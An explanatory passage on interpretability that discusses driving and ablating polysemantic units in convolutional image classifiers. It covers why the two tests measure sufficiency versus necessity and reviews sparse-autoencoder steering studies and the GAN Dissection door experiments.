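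Gradient-based estimates, like those that can screen units for ablation, could miss it too. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), a paper on language models, uses such an estimate to predict how a small push affects a later feature. In the toy network, the gradient of $C$ with respect to $U$ is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. On a neutral picture the gradient starts at 0, so the estimate predicts no change in $C$, even though a stronger push will make $C$ fire.

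Reading the weights is also hard when the later units are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, that connection amounts to 25 connections, which we can't consider one at a time.

To test whether context determines the effect of driving 4e:55, we could drive it on three sets of pictures: cats seen from behind, cars seen from the side, and neutral scenes such as brick walls. We would first check that the unit is nearly inactive on all of them, then add the same amount to its activation at the object's position.

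| How later layers use the signal | Cat-like pictures | Car-like pictures | Neutral pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other units direct it to one class or the other | Cat logits rise | Car logits rise | Little change |
| It adds to both, whatever else is present | Both rise | Both rise | Both rise |
| It affects only cat classes | Cat logits rise | Car logits don't rise | Cat logits may rise |

We should compare these results with those for a unit in the same layer that responds only to cats. Driving that unit may also raise cat logits most on cat-like pictures, because later cat units are already close to their thresholds there. Car-like pictures are more informative, because driving 4e:55 should raise the car logits there and driving the cat unit shouldn't. Driving 4e:55 on the background of the same pictures would show whether the added activation has to be in the same place as the fur or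 metal.

Even the first pattern in the table wouldn't prove that 4e:55 responds to two features. The unit could detect a single feature, such as paired bright spots, and feed the same later units, while fur and metal distinguish cats from cars. A flat car curve also wouldn't prove that the classifier ignores the unit's response to cars. If many units share the car feature, as mixed4d's dog units seem to share a dog feature, we might have to drive several of them together to see an effect.

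### Strengths and combinations that no image produces

Later layers are trained only on the activations that training images produce. If a unit never exceeds 8 on real images, the effect of driving it to 80 may have little to do with its normal role.

Driving a unit within its natural range can still produce an unnatural overall pattern of activations. A real cat's face excites many units at once, but driving 4e:55 alone produces only that unit's part of the pattern. Copying the maps of several units from one photograph is more realistic, but then we can't attribute the effect to any one of them. As with ablation, it helps to drive other units by a similar amount and see whether they have the same effect.

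The strength at which a unit is driven might determine which feature it appears to signal. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that, in language models, different concepts tend to occupy different ranges of a polysemantic neuron's activation. If 4e:55's activation were usually between 2 and 4 for cars and between 6 and 8 for cats, setting it to 3 would imitate a car and setting it to 7 would imitate a cat. Later units with suitable thresholds could respond differently to these two values, so measuring the classifier's output at many strengths is more useful than testing one "high" setting.

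Very weak pushes, by contrast, may have tiny effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) steered features in language models by a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. The median change in the answer's probability was between 0.02% and 0.09%. A correlational score for the same features was typically 130 to 400 times larger than the steering effect. The two had opposite signs for 21% to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the setting, so a feature that correlates with an answer doesn't necessarily make it more likely.

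### Sufficiency and necessity

Driving tests whether a unit's activity is *sufficient* to raise a class's logit on a given picture, while ablation tests whether it is *necessary* for the logit the class already has. Two of the toy networks show why one can't replace the other:

| Unit | Ablate it | Drive it from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, one of the two car units that back each other up | Car logit on a car picture stays at 1 | Car logit on a picture without a car rises from 0 to 1 |
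| U, which needs fur to excite the cat unit | Cat unit falls from 0.5 to 0 on a furry cat that excites U | Cat unit stays at 0 on a neutral picture |

A would look useless if it were only ablated, and U would look useless if it were only driven on neutral pictures. The effect of driving A also depends on the picture. On a car picture, where both A and B are already at 1, driving A to 2 raises the inhibiting unit as much as the exciting one, so the car logit stays at 1.

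A driving experiment can also make a unit look far more important than it is. Ablation can't remove more than the unit's current activation, but driving can add as much as we like. The last-layer unit in the previous section adds only 0.01 to the car logit, but it would add 1.0 if we raised its average activation from 0.02 to 2.0. This would show that the connection exists but would be poor evidence that the classifier relies on the unit to recognise cars.

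*Signal in the Noise* (2025) reports this kind of asymmetry in language models. Some highly polysemantic neurons had strong connections to more than 500 groups of features. Masking these neurons affected the output less than masking neurons that were less polysemantic, but amplifying them often had a far greater effect. Masking could have had a small effect because other neurons compensated, and amplification could have had a large one because it pushed activations unnaturally high.

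### Driving features in vision models

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how driving a polysemantic unit in a convolutional classifier changes the logits. Most related work changes features found by sparse autoencoders, and each of those features is spread over many units.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe how to change one such feature in a vision transformer. They convert the layer's activations into features, change one feature's value, and convert the result back. The autoencoder doesn't reproduce the original activations perfectly, so they also add back the part it missed. Otherwise, the autoencoder's errors, rather than the feature, might change the output.

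*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) zeroes a feature in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, either at its strongest position or at all 49 positions. It compares the result with suppressing a random feature and with passing the activations through the autoencoder unchanged. The same controls would suit a driving experiment, but the paper only suppresses features.

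Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, enhanced and suppressed features in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise ten classes. One picture showed both a church and a golf ball, and the network labelled it "church". Either enhancing the golf ball feature or suppressing the church feature changed the label to "golf ball". On the test set, suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with little effect on other classes.

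The closest case to a unit with two meanings is a "tower" feature, which both churches and column-shaped petrol pumps activate. Enhancing it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered that accuracy but had little effect on accuracy for churches. Flovik suggests that the classifier can also recognize churches by other features, such as stained glass. Church logits may still have fallen without changing many predictions. The unit isn't polysemantic, though, because a tower is a single visual feature that the two classes share.

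Enhancing the tower feature also slightly lowered accuracy on chain saws. Flovik infers that the feature inhibits that class, but the petrol pump logit could have risen above the chain saw logit on some pictures without any inhibition. Plotting the logits would distinguish between these explanations.

Flovik's main method isn't quite driving, because it scales the weights of the final layer instead of adding to activations. For each unit $j$, it multiplies the outgoing weights by

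$$\max(0,\ 1 \pm \alpha|c_j|)$$

Here $c_j$ is the feature's contribution to the unit and $\alpha$ is the strength. A unit that is at zero on an image still contributes nothing, however much we enlarge its weights. The formula also does not depend on the sign of $c_j$, so "enhancing" a feature strengthens the influence of units that the feature normally lowers. Flovik also tested additive steering, which shifts this layer by the same amount on every image, but used it only to suppress classes.

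The experiments do show that testing only one suppression strength could give a misleading result. As Flovik suppressed the church feature more strongly, accuracy stayed steady and then fell sharply. A gradual fall in the logit can produce this pattern, because the prediction doesn't change until another class has a higher logit. In some retrained versions of the network, accuracy on a few classes fell and then partly recovered as suppression increased.

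*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) covers many more features, though not in a convolutional network. It fixes one feature at a chosen strength across the whole image and measures how CLIP's probabilities change over 5,000 words. The feature's score is the sum of the squared changes, which is about 1 if nearly all the probability moves to one word and about 0.1 if the probability is split evenly among ten. At a strength of 150, above which nothing further changed, 1,322 of 12,000 features scored over 0.10, and about 100 moved all the probability to one word.

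Other features had little effect or spread probability over hundreds of words. The paper suggests that such features may need to act with others, in which case driving them alone produces unnatural activations. The score also can't identify polysemantic features. As the paper notes, a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score the same as one that promotes two closely related words.

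The researchers also drove individual neurons. A quarter of the neurons in one layer gave access to about 50 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 550 for a quarter of the features. But the layer has 64 times as many features as neurons, so the samples contained about 12,000 features and only about 190 neurons. The difference in coverage therefore doesn't mean that a typical feature is easier to steer than a typical neuron.

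### Adding doors to generated pictures

The effect of context is much easier to see in an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into a picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied a convolutional generator of church scenes. They chose 20 early-layer units that helped produce doors and forced them on at a single position, setting each unit to its average value where the generator normally draws a door.

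The same intervention produced doors whose size, colour and style suited each building, but it produced no door on trees or in the sky. In their later paper, Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units that best matched doors and tested every position in 10,000 generated pictures. Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially over existing windows, and almost never in trees or sky.

Bau and colleagues followed the signal through the later layers. Its effect grew until the twelfth layer, and by the fourteenth it was stronger near buildings than near trees and sky. So the units' effect depended on the surrounding activations, as the effect of $U$ depended on fur and metal. But the researchers drove 20 units chosen for one object, so the experiment doesn't show how a generator handles a single unit with two meanings.

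In generators too, units that are sufficient to produce an object are not always necessary for it. In a generator of conference rooms, removing 20 units chosen for tables or chairs made those objects smaller or sparser but rarely eliminated them. For people, curtains and windows, removing 20 units erased most of the object.

A list of class scores is harder to interpret than an output picture, which shows what appeared and where. If a door appears on a wall, we can see its shape and whether anything else changed. A classifier might have no class for doors, so the same kind of signal could show up only as slightly higher scores for "church", "barn" and "garage". Damage is also harder to notice in class scores. If we drive a unit too hard, a picture may turn to noise, but a classifier still gives every class a score and may even give one a high probability.

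A classifier's units act after the picture exists, so driving one shows what the network does with its signal but not what normally causes that signal. Driving a generator's unit has the advantage of showing what the unit helps to draw, because it acts before the picture exists.

A possible compromise is to reconstruct a picture from a vision model's altered activations. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does this for features in a vision transformer. Changing a small set of related features gradually turned a bird's brown neck grey with black spots, while a less selective method soon changed the lighting and appearance of the whole picture. A similar reconstruction for 4e:55 could show whether driving it adds whiskers, headlights or just distortion. We would still need the logits to tell whether the classifier uses the change, because the reconstruction comes from a separate network.
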